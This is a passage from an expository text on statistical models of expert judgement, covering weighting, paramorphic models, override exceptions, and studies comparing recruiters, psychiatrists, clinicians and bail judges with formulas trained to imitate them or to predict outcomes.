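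The scale of a cue can also matter. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their models 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers did better than their own models. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgements, 72 per cent of the models did better than their officers. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly without any weights.

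### When the weights do matter

The claim that backward weights keep 80 per cent of the validity assumed uncorrelated cues. For standardised cues with correlation *r*, the average product of X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 2 + 2 + *r* + 4*r*, or 4 + 5*r*. The average square of either sum is 1 + 4 + 4*r*, or 5 + 4*r*. The correlation between the two sums is therefore

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

| Correlation between the cues | X + 2Y with 2X + Y | X + Y with 2X + Y |
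|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.71 |

When two cues have a strong positive correlation, a case that is strong on one is usually strong on the other, so any positive weights will produce much the same ranking. When the correlation is strongly negative, most cases are strong on one cue and weak on the other, so the ranking depends on which cue has more weight. At correlations below −0.8, the two rules tend to rank the cases in opposite orders.

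Selection produces correlations like these. Suppose that test scores and grades are unrelated among a university's applicants, and that it admits the 10% with the highest totals. A student with a poor test score therefore needs excellent grades to be admitted. If both cues follow bell curves, their correlation among the admitted students is −0.71. The agreement between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls from 0.80 among the applicants to 0.21 among the admitted students.

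Dawes, who wrote about this problem in *Science* in 1975, notes that studies of admissions can follow only the people accepted, and that the predictors tend to be negatively related to each other among those people. There is a hint of this in his Oregon data, where random weights reached 81 per cent of the validity of equal weights. With three uncorrelated cues, they would have reached 87 per cent.

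He also knew of at least four universities that used a linear model to screen applicants and then had people choose among those above the cut-off. The exact weights matter least at the screening stage. Among the applicants who remained, small differences in weighting could change who got a place.

Stillwell and Edwards found that removing plainly inferior options also makes a decision more sensitive to the weights. A buyer can reject a flat that is both smaller and more expensive than another without using weights. Once such flats are gone, a larger flat always costs more, so the choice depends on how much weight the buyer gives to size and price.

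In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city accepted the bullet that scored highest. Dawes points out in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the rest, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on one of them. Any positive weights would have picked one of the eight. But the two sides had been arguing about which of the eight to pick, and the flat maximum gives no reason to think that equal weights settled that question correctly.

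### Paramorphic models

The flat maximum also makes it hard to infer an expert's weights from a well-fitting model. If an expert follows 2X + Y exactly and the cues are uncorrelated, a formula with equal weights will still correlate 0.95 with the expert's judgements. Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful in practice but are "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

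Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Paul Hoffman had named this limitation with a term from mineralogy, in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. In the same way, a formula may predict a person's judgements correctly without describing how the person reached them. Hoffman gives the example of a judge whose scores equal X + Y. The positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY gives the same scores (as long as they are positive), so no number of judgements could show which calculation the judge was doing.

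Fitted weights can mislead even about which cues matter. In another of Hoffman's examples, the first cue correlates at 0.40 with the judgements and the second not at all, but the two cues correlate at 0.71 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a standardised weight of 0.80 and the second −0.57. Despite its size, the second weight only subtracts the part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgements, and it would be the same if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements and dividing by the squared correlation between model and judge, which gives the two cues shares of 1 and 0 in this example.

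Hoffman also compared fitted weights with the weights judges said they had used. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much each had counted. The first judge's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the linear model, which was as high as that judge's consistency allowed. The second judge's correlated at 0.83. But the second judge's stated weights agreed closely with the fitted ones, while the first judge's differed noticeably on three of the nine, despite the model's better fit.

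A third judge, a counselling psychologist, rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. He described a complicated method in which he mostly ignored scores close to the average and considered some scores only in pairs. Hoffman turned this description into a formula with curves and products, which correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he warned against drawing conclusions from a sample of one. Hoffman's formula may also have been a poor translation of what the psychologist meant.

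### Vetoes and broken legs

A weighted sum lets strength on one cue make up for weakness on another. Many experts say they don't work like that. An employer may reject anyone without a licence, however good the references, and a corn judge may throw out any ear with mould on it.

A linear model can fit a judge surprisingly well even if the judge never lets a strength on one cue make up for a weakness on another. Suppose a judge scores each candidate by the lower of two standardised cue values. If the cues are uncorrelated and normally distributed, these scores correlate at 0.86 with the sum of the cues. That is higher than the average fit of 0.77 in the lens model reviews, so an ordinary good fit does not rule out a judge who allows no compensation. The two rules disagree about candidates who are high on one cue and low on the other. A candidate two standard deviations above average on one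 cue and two below on the other is average according to the sum but near the bottom according to the judge. Such candidates are more common when the cues correlate at −0.5, and the fit then drops to 0.69.

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, looked for this kind of failure in people choosing apartments from sets of different sizes. People used the information differently as the set size changed, and the weights in the fitted model shifted as Johnson and Meyer had expected. They had also expected the model to predict less accurately but did not find this, so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change in how people chose.

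If an expert can state a veto in advance, an analyst can add it to the formula as a separate rule. Other exceptions are too rare to list. Meehl's example, from his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, is an equation that gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. No regression would have a weight for broken legs, because hardly any past cases would include one. If an expert once allowed for a broken leg, that adjustment would end up in the model's residuals with everything else the model leaves out.

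People find too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula. Dawes recounts that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and dropped it because it made obvious errors. He knew of no clinician who had been found to do better than the formula overall, but the clinicians' own errors were presumably less obvious to them. Dawes also points out that when an admissions committee takes a low-scoring applicant because of some special talent, it rejects a higher-scoring applicant whose talents it may never have looked into.

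Overriding a formula makes sense when the new fact is plain and its effect is nearly certain, as with a broken leg. A general impression that a case is unusual is a much weaker reason.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Modern work on moral judgement has examined the gap between a model's fit and people's reasoning more directly. Several research groups have fitted linear models to people's choices between hypothetical patients, aiming to build AI tools that would follow the public's values in allocating organs. These models have no outcome to predict, since no later event shows who should have received the kidney, so the case for them depends on how well they represent what people think.

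Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Three times, each participant chose which of two patients should get a transplant and explained the choice. The descriptions gave the years of life each patient could expect to gain, the number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

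Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For two participants, dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Another looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the patients would gain a similar number of years. Four of the twenty changed their minds about whether something mattered during the interview.

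Keswani and colleagues argue that linear models misdescribe this reasoning, because they give each feature a fixed weight that does not depend on the others. Yet when participants saw five descriptions of how people decide, many picked the one about assigning weights to features and adding them up as closest to their own method. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much.

These interviews did not test how well a linear model would have predicted the choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, using 55 other people who had made many such choices in two earlier studies. They fitted models to each person separately and tested them on choices they had held back. One was a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the differences between two patients into a probability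 of choosing the first. Another was their own two-stage model, which learns a curve or step for each feature, and can let one feature change the effect of the others, before adding the results.

The logistic model predicted 90 per cent of choices in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. The two-stage model predicted 90 per cent in both, so its extra detail made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did change the account of how people chose. For one participant, the logistic model correctly showed that dependents and alcohol were the most important features and that past crimes were nearly irrelevant. The two-stage model also showed that having one dependent instead of none counted far more than having two instead of one, and that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents. It predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices, against 76 per cent for the logistic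 model.

The difference could matter a great deal to a patient. Someone who cares whether a patient has dependents, but not how many, would treat a parent of one and a parent of four as equal on that point. A linear model fitted to the same person's choices would favour the parent of four. That advantage would be three times as large as the one it gives a parent of one over a patient with no children.

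Hoffman's warning applies to the two-stage model too. It predicts the participants' choices and resembles what people say in interviews, but this does not prove that they reason that way. Cousins and colleagues could check a model against the true process only for decision-makers they had invented. One of these gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with at least one dependent and a point to each who had waited more than six years, with some random error added to the difference between the two patients' scores. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. The logistic model's weights did not reveal them, although it predicted 74 per cent of the choices, nearly as many as the two-stage model's 76 per cent.

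## Hiring: when experts weigh the wrong things

By the mid-1960s, psychologists were discussing whether a computer could assign people to positions by applying a model of the person who had done it before. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1965), Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser expected the computer's assignments to be somewhat more valid than the judge's own, because a judge's standards and attention fluctuate. But they had reservations, which Goldberg quotes, about copying judges with "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", because the computer would weight the information just as badly.

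Armstrong gives academic peer review as an example of a bad rule that consistency would make worse. In experiments, reviewers have been biased against new findings, especially surprising and important ones. Researchers with such findings, he writes, "should hope that the system is unreliable", because reviewers may eventually lapse and accept the work.

This is consistent with the lens model equation, in which removing noise from a judge with some valid skill can only raise validity, because validity is an average over all cases and the harm can fall on a few. Suppose a recruiter's scores are half rule and half noise, and the rule is sound except that it takes one standard deviation off anyone who did not attend a famous college. If the recruiter interviews 10 per cent of the applicants from famous colleges, 2.3 per cent of the others pass the same cut-off (assuming bell curves). If a formula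 applies the rule without noise, and 10 per cent of the applicants from famous colleges still pass, only 1.1 per cent of the others do. The formula has a higher validity than the recruiter, yet it roughly halves the chances of the applicants the rule undervalues.

### Interviewers and sales managers

Armstrong describes two studies that compared the judgements of personnel experts, and of models of those experts, with how the people they judged later fared. In the first, published in 1986, Dougherty, Ebert and Callender had three corporate interviewers, with 6 to 26 years of experience, watch the same 120 taped interviews. Each interviewer rated every applicant on eight dimensions, using nine-point scales, and a model built from those ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the interviewer's overall judgements. The company eventually hired 57 of the applicants, and their supervisors rated their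 work after about ten months. The individual interviewers' predictions correlated with the supervisors' ratings at only about 0.06.

The models did much better than two of the interviewers and tied with the third, which Armstrong counts as a large gain. Removing noise can't explain a large gain, since with a fit of 0.9 it would raise a validity of 0.06 only to about 0.07. Either the interviewers' departures from their own rules tended to be mistakes, or luck played a part. Luck is a real possibility because there were only 57 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.20 to 0.32. The cues were also the interviewers' own impressions, so if an interviewer misread an applicant, the error entered the model before any weighting.

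In a 1976 study, Roose and Doherty asked 16 sales managers to predict the success of 200 life insurance agents from 64 pieces of information. They cut the 64 down to five by stepwise regression, which adds or drops items one at a time according to how much they improve the fit. They then tested their models of the managers' judgements on another 160 agents. The models were barely more accurate than the individual managers, and a model of the managers' consensus was no more accurate than their combined forecasts.

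An equal-weights rule, whose cues Roose and Doherty had chosen by a regression on the agents' actual results, did better than the models of the managers. Equal weights take no skill to set, so the advantage must have come largely from the choice of cues. Armstrong infers that the managers were not using the best ones. The more experienced managers were consistent but no more accurate than the rest.

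### Suspicious patients

A comparison of accuracy can show that experts are going wrong without showing where. To find where, an analyst has to compare how the experts use each cue with how that cue actually relates to the outcome. *Psychiatrists' judgments of dangerousness in patients on an acute care unit* (Werner and colleagues, 1984) made this comparison for 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 hospital patients would become violent. The psychiatrists put the most emphasis on hostility, agitation, previous assaults and suspiciousness.

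According to Armstrong, suspiciousness correlated at 0.49 with the psychiatrists' predictions but at −0.03 with assaults in the seven days after admission. Hostility and previous assaults were related to the actual assaults. With only 40 patients, a weak link between suspiciousness and violence could have gone undetected, but a correlation near 0.49 very likely would not have. A model of these psychiatrists would have raised the danger score of every suspicious patient. An analyst could not have told from the predictions alone which of the three cues were related to assaults, because the psychiatrists relied on all of them.

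Armstrong thinks models of experts could help correct such mistakes. Recruiters may favour tall, good-looking applicants without realising it, and a fitted model could show them that they do. This would work only if the analyst recorded height and looks, which few recruiters would list among their reasons.

### What the formula learns to predict

An employer with good records does not have to copy its recruiters. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes several ways to train a formula that screens résumés. A vendor can train it to predict which applicants the recruiters chose to interview, which makes it a model of the expert in the sense used so far. Or the vendor can train it to predict who got the job, counting everyone the recruiters never interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues report that both methods are common, but they used neither, because both assume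 that the recruiters' decisions were right. They trained their own formulas only on applicants who had been interviewed, so that a rejected résumé counted as missing information instead of a failure.

The choice matters most when recruiters are biased, as the economist Bo Cowgill shows with a model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020). In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger type of candidate passes the interview with probability p₁, and the weaker type with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but moods and distractions add noise, so the recruiter still picks the stronger type with a probability *q* of less than one half.

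Cowgill's algorithm sees only each candidate's type and whether an offer followed. Stronger candidates get an offer with probability *q*p₁ and weaker ones with probability (1 − *q*)p₀. The algorithm therefore favours the stronger type only if

*q* > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose that stronger candidates pass 60 per cent of the time and weaker ones 20 per cent. The algorithm then overcomes the bias only if the recruiter picks stronger candidates more than a quarter of the time. The table gives the share of interviews that end in an offer under each way of choosing.

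| | Recruiter picks the stronger type 20% of the time | Recruiter picks the stronger type 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | 28% | 32% |
| Formula trained on the recruiter's choices | 20% | 20% |
| Formula trained on offers, with everyone else a failure | 20% | 60% |
| Formula trained only on interviewed candidates | 60% | 60% |

The copy of the recruiter does worse than the recruiter in both columns. It always chooses the type that the recruiter usually chose, so the stronger candidates no longer get even an occasional interview. A model trained on offers makes the same choice if the recruiter is too consistent, but it chooses the stronger type if the recruiter is noisy enough. A noisy recruiter interviews some candidates they would normally reject, and the interview results show that those candidates were good. If the two types were closer in quality, with pass rates of 30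 and 20 per cent, the recruiter would have to pick the stronger type 40 per cent of the time for training on offers to give the right result.

If a recruiter never interviewed the stronger type of candidate, there would be no data on them from which to build a formula. The argument also assumes that the noise in choosing whom to interview is unrelated to candidates' quality, and that the interviews are reasonably fair. If interviewers mark down the stronger type heavily enough, no amount of this noise will correct the bias.

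This casts doubt on two standard practices. Analysts usually prefer an algorithm that fits past data closely, but in Cowgill's model the fit is best where biased recruiters were consistent, and there the algorithm only repeats their bias. Analysts also like to train algorithms on experts' decisions, but Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, warns that these may be worse training data than other people's decisions if the experts are not noisy enough.

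### A coin toss for 800 applicants

Cowgill tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on four years of applications, several hundred thousand in all, to predict who would get an offer. Applicants the recruiters never interviewed counted as failures. The inputs were education, work history, listed skills and counts of the words in each résumé, and the recruiters could see all of this information.

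Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and the other half were left to the recruiters. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Recruiters working on their own chose about half of the algorithm's candidates, and the experiment added another 30 per cent whom they would have rejected, usually for lack of qualifications.

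Of those extra candidates, 37 per cent passed their interviews. They were 14 per cent more likely to pass and get an offer than the candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters liked, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. The gains came from applicants with unusual backgrounds, including people without an elite degree, a referral or previous experience.

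The random draw makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of old records. However, it comes from one job at one location, and Cowgill's 2020 draft is unfinished, with several comparison figures left blank and no text under the heading "Role of Noise". Cowgill writes in the introduction that the largest effects came from candidates whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts, but he doesn't show the analysis.

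Cowgill also reports that a small linear formula could recover between 70 and 90 per cent of the algorithm's benefit, although the draft has no table to support the range. The recruiters' main problem was misjudging a small number of cues. The formula approximated the algorithm, which had learned from offers, so a weighted sum could express a better policy than the recruiters'. An equally simple formula fitted to the recruiters' own choices would have kept their misjudgements. Cowgill adds that finding the right weights may require building the large model first. This fits Dawes's view that the hard part is choosing the cues, which here meant finding a few useful ones among over a million possible variables per résumé.

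### A close fit to the wrong target

Li and colleagues fitted two models at the same Fortune 500 firm, one to imitate its recruiters and one to predict outcomes, so their study is the most direct test of imitation in hiring. The firm was recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, and nine out of ten interviews still ended without a hire.

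Both formulas were logistic models. Li and colleagues trained them on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from 2018 and early 2019. The copy predicted whom the recruiters would interview, and the outcome model predicted which interviewed applicants would end up with a job. The copy had the better fit. It ranked an interviewed applicant above one who was not interviewed 77 per cent of the time, while the outcome model ranked a successful interviewee above an unsuccessful one 64 per cent of the time.

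The copy's scores nevertheless did not predict who got a job; if anything, the relation was slightly negative. Li and colleagues used each formula to select the highest-scoring applicants among those interviewed, then looked at the cases where the selections differed.

| Share of interviewees each formula could pick | Hired, if only the copy picked them | Hired, if only the outcome model picked them |
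|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.8% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

One objection is that all of these people had already got past a recruiter. The recruiters might have been very good at rejecting hopeless applicants, for whom there would be no interview results. Li and colleagues could check this because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot weak applicants, those who got past a strict recruiter should have done better than those who got past a lenient one, but they did not.

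The recruiters may instead have been looking for people who would do well in the job, even if fewer of them passed the interviews. The firm had performance ratings for only 180 of the workers in the data. Among those, people with high scores from the copy were less likely to get a top rating. The group is small and unusual, but its ratings don't support this explanation.

Learning from results also had a serious drawback. The outcome model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4 per cent, under the recruiters, to 4.2 per cent. A formula that always picks the applicants with the best predicted results tends to favour groups with a track record, and it yields little information about anyone else. Li and colleagues therefore built another version that adds a bonus to the predicted chance of a hire. The bonus is larger for applicants unlike those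 in the training data, because interviewing them would teach the firm more.

With the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share rose to 24.3 per cent. Li and colleagues estimate that 27 per cent of the applicants this version chose would have been hired, against 32 per cent for the plain outcome model and 10 per cent for the recruiters. These estimates come from old records, and neither formula was used to choose who got an interview. The bonus deliberately adds the kind of experimentation that Cowgill's recruiters provided by accident. An employer that replaces noisy recruiters with a fixed formula loses their accidental experiments, so it will need to run some deliberate ones to find out whether the formula is still right.

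### Amazon's tool and current screening

The best-known case of a formula learning an employer's habits is a résumé tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), a study of cultural bias in AI hiring, the tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club" because it had learned from male-dominated hiring data. A company can get this result even if it leaves applicants' sex out of the data, since a club or college may reveal an applicant's sex. Li and colleagues mention an audit of another résumé tool, which found that the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. They also cite an interview study in which a recruiter at an elite firm said, "Anyone who plays squash I love", a preference that would appear as a positive weight on squash in a regression on that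 recruiter's choices.

The Amazon story shows that such a tool can carry a plainly bad weight, but it doesn't show whether women would have fared worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters. Cowgill points out that the sign of a weight isn't enough to determine this, because an algorithm may penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them if the recruiters it replaces penalised them more. At Li and colleagues' firm, the outcome model would have raised the share of women among interviewees from 34 to 41 per cent.

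Newer studies compare AI with human recruiters, and their results conflict. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined a real recruitment platform on which recruiters could search a database of CVs, rely on automatic matching or combine the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both sexes than the purely automatic ones, and more deliberation made them fairer still. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues ran a field experiment with AI assessment of recorded interviews. The human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that were absent from the AI's, and the results suggest that the AI detected soft skills the recruiters overlooked. Cowgill had similarly found that interviewers rated his algorithm's candidates higher on leadership and cultural fit. Unlike Li and colleagues' study, neither of the 2026 comparisons separates the effect of copying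 recruiters from other differences between people and software.

The largest recent study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from a single vendor. About 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications, and 15 per cent of Asian applicants', went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by the standards of US discrimination law. The study also ran applicants through the algorithms for jobs they had not applied for, and found that people would need to apply widely to be sure of reaching a human reader. Disparities alone do not prove that the algorithms copied anyone's prejudice. But when every employer has its own recruiters, someone whom one recruiter undervalues may do well with the next. A shared algorithm can remove that second chance, much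 as a formula removes the chance that a recruiter's inconsistent judgement will work in an applicant's favour.

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters who judged the algorithm's candidates without knowing its choice approved 60 per cent of those who had not withdrawn, while recruiters who knew the choice approved 85 per cent. Deferring to the algorithm did no harm there, because the recruiters' ratings added nothing to its predictions of who would pass. Deference is more worrying when the algorithm is biased. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes research in which seeing biased recommendations changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate. Taking an implicit bias test beforehand increased their selection of the disfavoured candidates by 13 per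 cent. If the algorithm copies the recruiters' judgements, reviewers are even less likely to object, because they would have made the same mistakes.

### When imitation is still defensible

An employer filling a new kind of job has no results to learn from, and a small employer may never have enough. Armstrong considers a model of the expert reasonable in such cases if the expert's judgements have some validity, which is most likely when the expert has had clear and accurate feedback. Such a model is also more attractive if the alternative is to leave each decision to one inexperienced person. In the early 1970s Ed Snider, who owned the Philadelphia Flyers ice hockey team, told Armstrong that his managers chose players with models of this kind. The managers had resisted at first, but agreed after a two-year trial that the models were better. This is only an anecdote. A hockey club can also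 watch its recruits play, while a corporate recruiter learns nothing more about the applicants they reject.

Armstrong recommends modelling at least five experts who differ from one another, for instance in which parts of the business they know. If they disagree about a cue, at least some of them must be wrong about it, so the employer knows to check that cue. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, as the sales managers' consensus showed. Armstrong also advises refitting the formula once real outcomes are available.

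For that, an employer has to interview some applicants whom the formula would reject, preferably chosen at random, and record how they do. A company with thousands of past interviews on file has much less reason to copy its recruiters. Li and colleagues trained a formula on only 2,617 interviewed applicants and ordinary résumé data, and it did far better than one that copied recruiters.

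## When the recorded outcome is not the goal

At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, the formula was better than the recruiters at finding applicants whom the firm would hire after an interview. The firm presumably also wanted people who would do the job well, but it had little information about that. Nearly all studies of models of experts have this limitation. They compare judgements with a recorded outcome, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a job offer, which may leave out much of what the decision was meant to achieve.

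### From the outcome to the goal

If a model correlates at *a* with the recorded outcome, and the outcome correlates at *b* with the goal, the correlation between the model and the goal lies within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The lower limit is the one that applied earlier to the chain from formula to expert to outcome. Both limits come from the kind of split used in the lens model equation, here dividing the model's score and the goal each into a part that follows the outcome and a remainder unrelated to it. The parts that follow the outcome contribute *ab* to the correlation between score and goal. The remainders contribute the square root in the formula multiplied by their own correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

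The models of Goldberg's clinicians had an average validity of 0.31 against the hospitals' diagnoses. Suppose those diagnoses were a very good record, correlating at 0.9 with the patients' true condition. Then *ab* is 0.28 and the square root is 0.41, so the models' correlation with the true condition could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely because they require the two remainders to be perfectly correlated. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the models' correlation with the true condition is 0.28.

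Let *a* be the model's validity, meaning its correlation with the recorded outcome, and let *b* be the correlation between that outcome and the goal. The model is guaranteed to correlate positively with the goal only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If *b* is 0.9, *a* must be above 0.44. Goldberg's outcome model, with a validity of 0.46, is just above that threshold.

The comparison between expert and model is even less certain. Goldberg's average clinician had a validity of 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the average model, and the clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.77 with their models. With these figures and a *b* of 0.9, the model could be ahead by as much as 0.32 in predicting the patients' true condition, or the clinician could be ahead by as much as 0.27. The clinician would be ahead if the residuals that the model discards reflected something real about the patients that the hospitals'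 diagnoses had missed. In practice nobody knows *b* either, because calculating it would require a measure of the goal.

### Independent conscripts

Models did worse than the experts in one of the studies Armstrong tallied, *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000), which used a database of structured interviews. According to Armstrong, 116 interviewers in the Israeli military rated the probability of success of 26,197 male conscripts on a scale from 1 to 5. The outcome was whether a conscript committed disciplinary offences, such as desertion, over the next three years. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, and models of the interviewers 0.216. With so many conscripts, the gap is probably not due to chance, though it is too small to matter much in practice.

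Armstrong thinks the interviewers used a wrong rule. They gave higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, but there is no obvious reason why independence would keep anyone out of trouble, and the models applied the mistake consistently. This can only be part of the explanation, because the interviewers' own ratings contained the same mistake. The lens model equation implies that a model does worse than its expert only if the expert's residuals contain valid information, so the interviewers must sometimes have departed from their usual rule in ways that helped to predict offences, perhaps because a conscript gave an alarming answer.

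Armstrong's remark about independence also supports a different reading, that the rule was sound but was tested against the wrong measure. The interviewers were predicting success, and an army may well want soldiers who can act without waiting for orders. Some of those soldiers may also be more likely to disobey orders. If so, the weight on independence served the goal, but judging it by recorded offences could only make it look like a mistake.

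Other military research suggests that disciplinary records measure something narrower than success. In *Integrity testing and the prediction of counterproductive behaviours in the military*, Fine, Goldenberg and Noam treat infractions as a measure of misconduct. Among 467 officer candidates, a test designed to predict infractions had a correlation of 0.26 with them. In *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar looked for a cheaper replacement for the Israeli army's personality interview, and they wanted to predict success in training. Checking the ratings of independence against training results as well as offences would help to decide between the two readings. If conscripts rated as independent did no better in training either, Armstrong's explanation would become much more convincing.

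Ganzach and colleagues conclude that combining an interviewer's separate ratings mechanically predicts better than the interviewer's overall judgement, and that using both predicts best. This is compatible with Armstrong's figures if the weights in the mechanical combination did not come from the interviewers. The benefit of using both suggests that the overall judgements contained some valid information that the separate ratings lacked.

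### Ratings by supervisors

Employers often measure job performance by managers' reviews. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of the outcomes that models predict, gives these reviews as a typical proxy. Some of the error in them is random, since a manager may forget things or see a worker on a bad day. Random error lowers the validity of every prediction method by the same proportion, so they all look worse but their ranking stays the same.

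Dawes gives enough detail about the Oregon faculty ratings to estimate how large this error can be. An average of 5.67 professors rated each student. About two-thirds of the variation in the ratings was between students, and the rest was disagreement between professors about the same student. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two professors' ratings of one student. Most employees have only one supervisor. If supervisors agree with one another about as well as those professors did, even a perfect prediction of their shared opinion would correlate at only about 0.77 with one supervisor's rating. That loss is substantial, but it cannot explain the 0.06 validity of the corporate interviewers whom Dougherty and colleagues studied, because correcting for it raises that figure only to 0.08.

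Errors that supervisors share with interviewers are more troublesome. If both groups overrate people who talk confidently, the interviewers' measured validity goes up for a reason unrelated to the work. A formula without a cue for confidence will then seem worse than it is. Asking more supervisors would not remove such errors.

A rating can also matter in its own right. Dawes chose faculty ratings as his outcome partly because professors' impressions largely determine what job a graduate gets. The ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of a graduate's job prospects, whether or not they measure the quality of the graduate's research.

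### Judges and bail

Bail decisions make a better test because the law defines their purpose narrowly. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In New York State, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from information such as the current charge and the criminal record. The algorithm, which added up the outputs of many small decision trees, improved on the judges' decisions, but so did a standard logistic regression.

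The judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those they released, 56.3 per cent missed a court date.

Jailed defendants cannot miss court, so the records show outcomes only for people whom judges released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who never release young defendants with gang tattoos. If the data don't mention tattoos, the young defendants who were released will make all young defendants look safe. An algorithm that released more young defendants could do much more harm than the records suggest.

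Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so the judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of their defendants. The researchers worked out what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed the riskiest of those released defendants until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They had records of how the released defendants behaved, so they did not have to guess how people in jail would have behaved.

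They also trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, ranked defendants by how likely the judges were to jail them, and ran the same comparison. This "predicted judge" is a model of the expert, but more flexible than a weighted sum. The table compares both algorithms with the second most lenient fifth of judges, who jailed an additional 6.6 per cent of defendants.

| Who chose the additional defendants to jail | Fall in missed court dates at the same jailing rate | Additional jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
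|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Algorithm trained on missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The predicted judge achieved between a third and a half of the improvement possible with outcome data. It combined the habits of many judges, so some of its success might have come from averaging, as with the pooled ratings of Goldberg's clinicians. But Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted separate models to individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also did better than the judges' actual decisions. The researchers conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual practice, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly adds noise.

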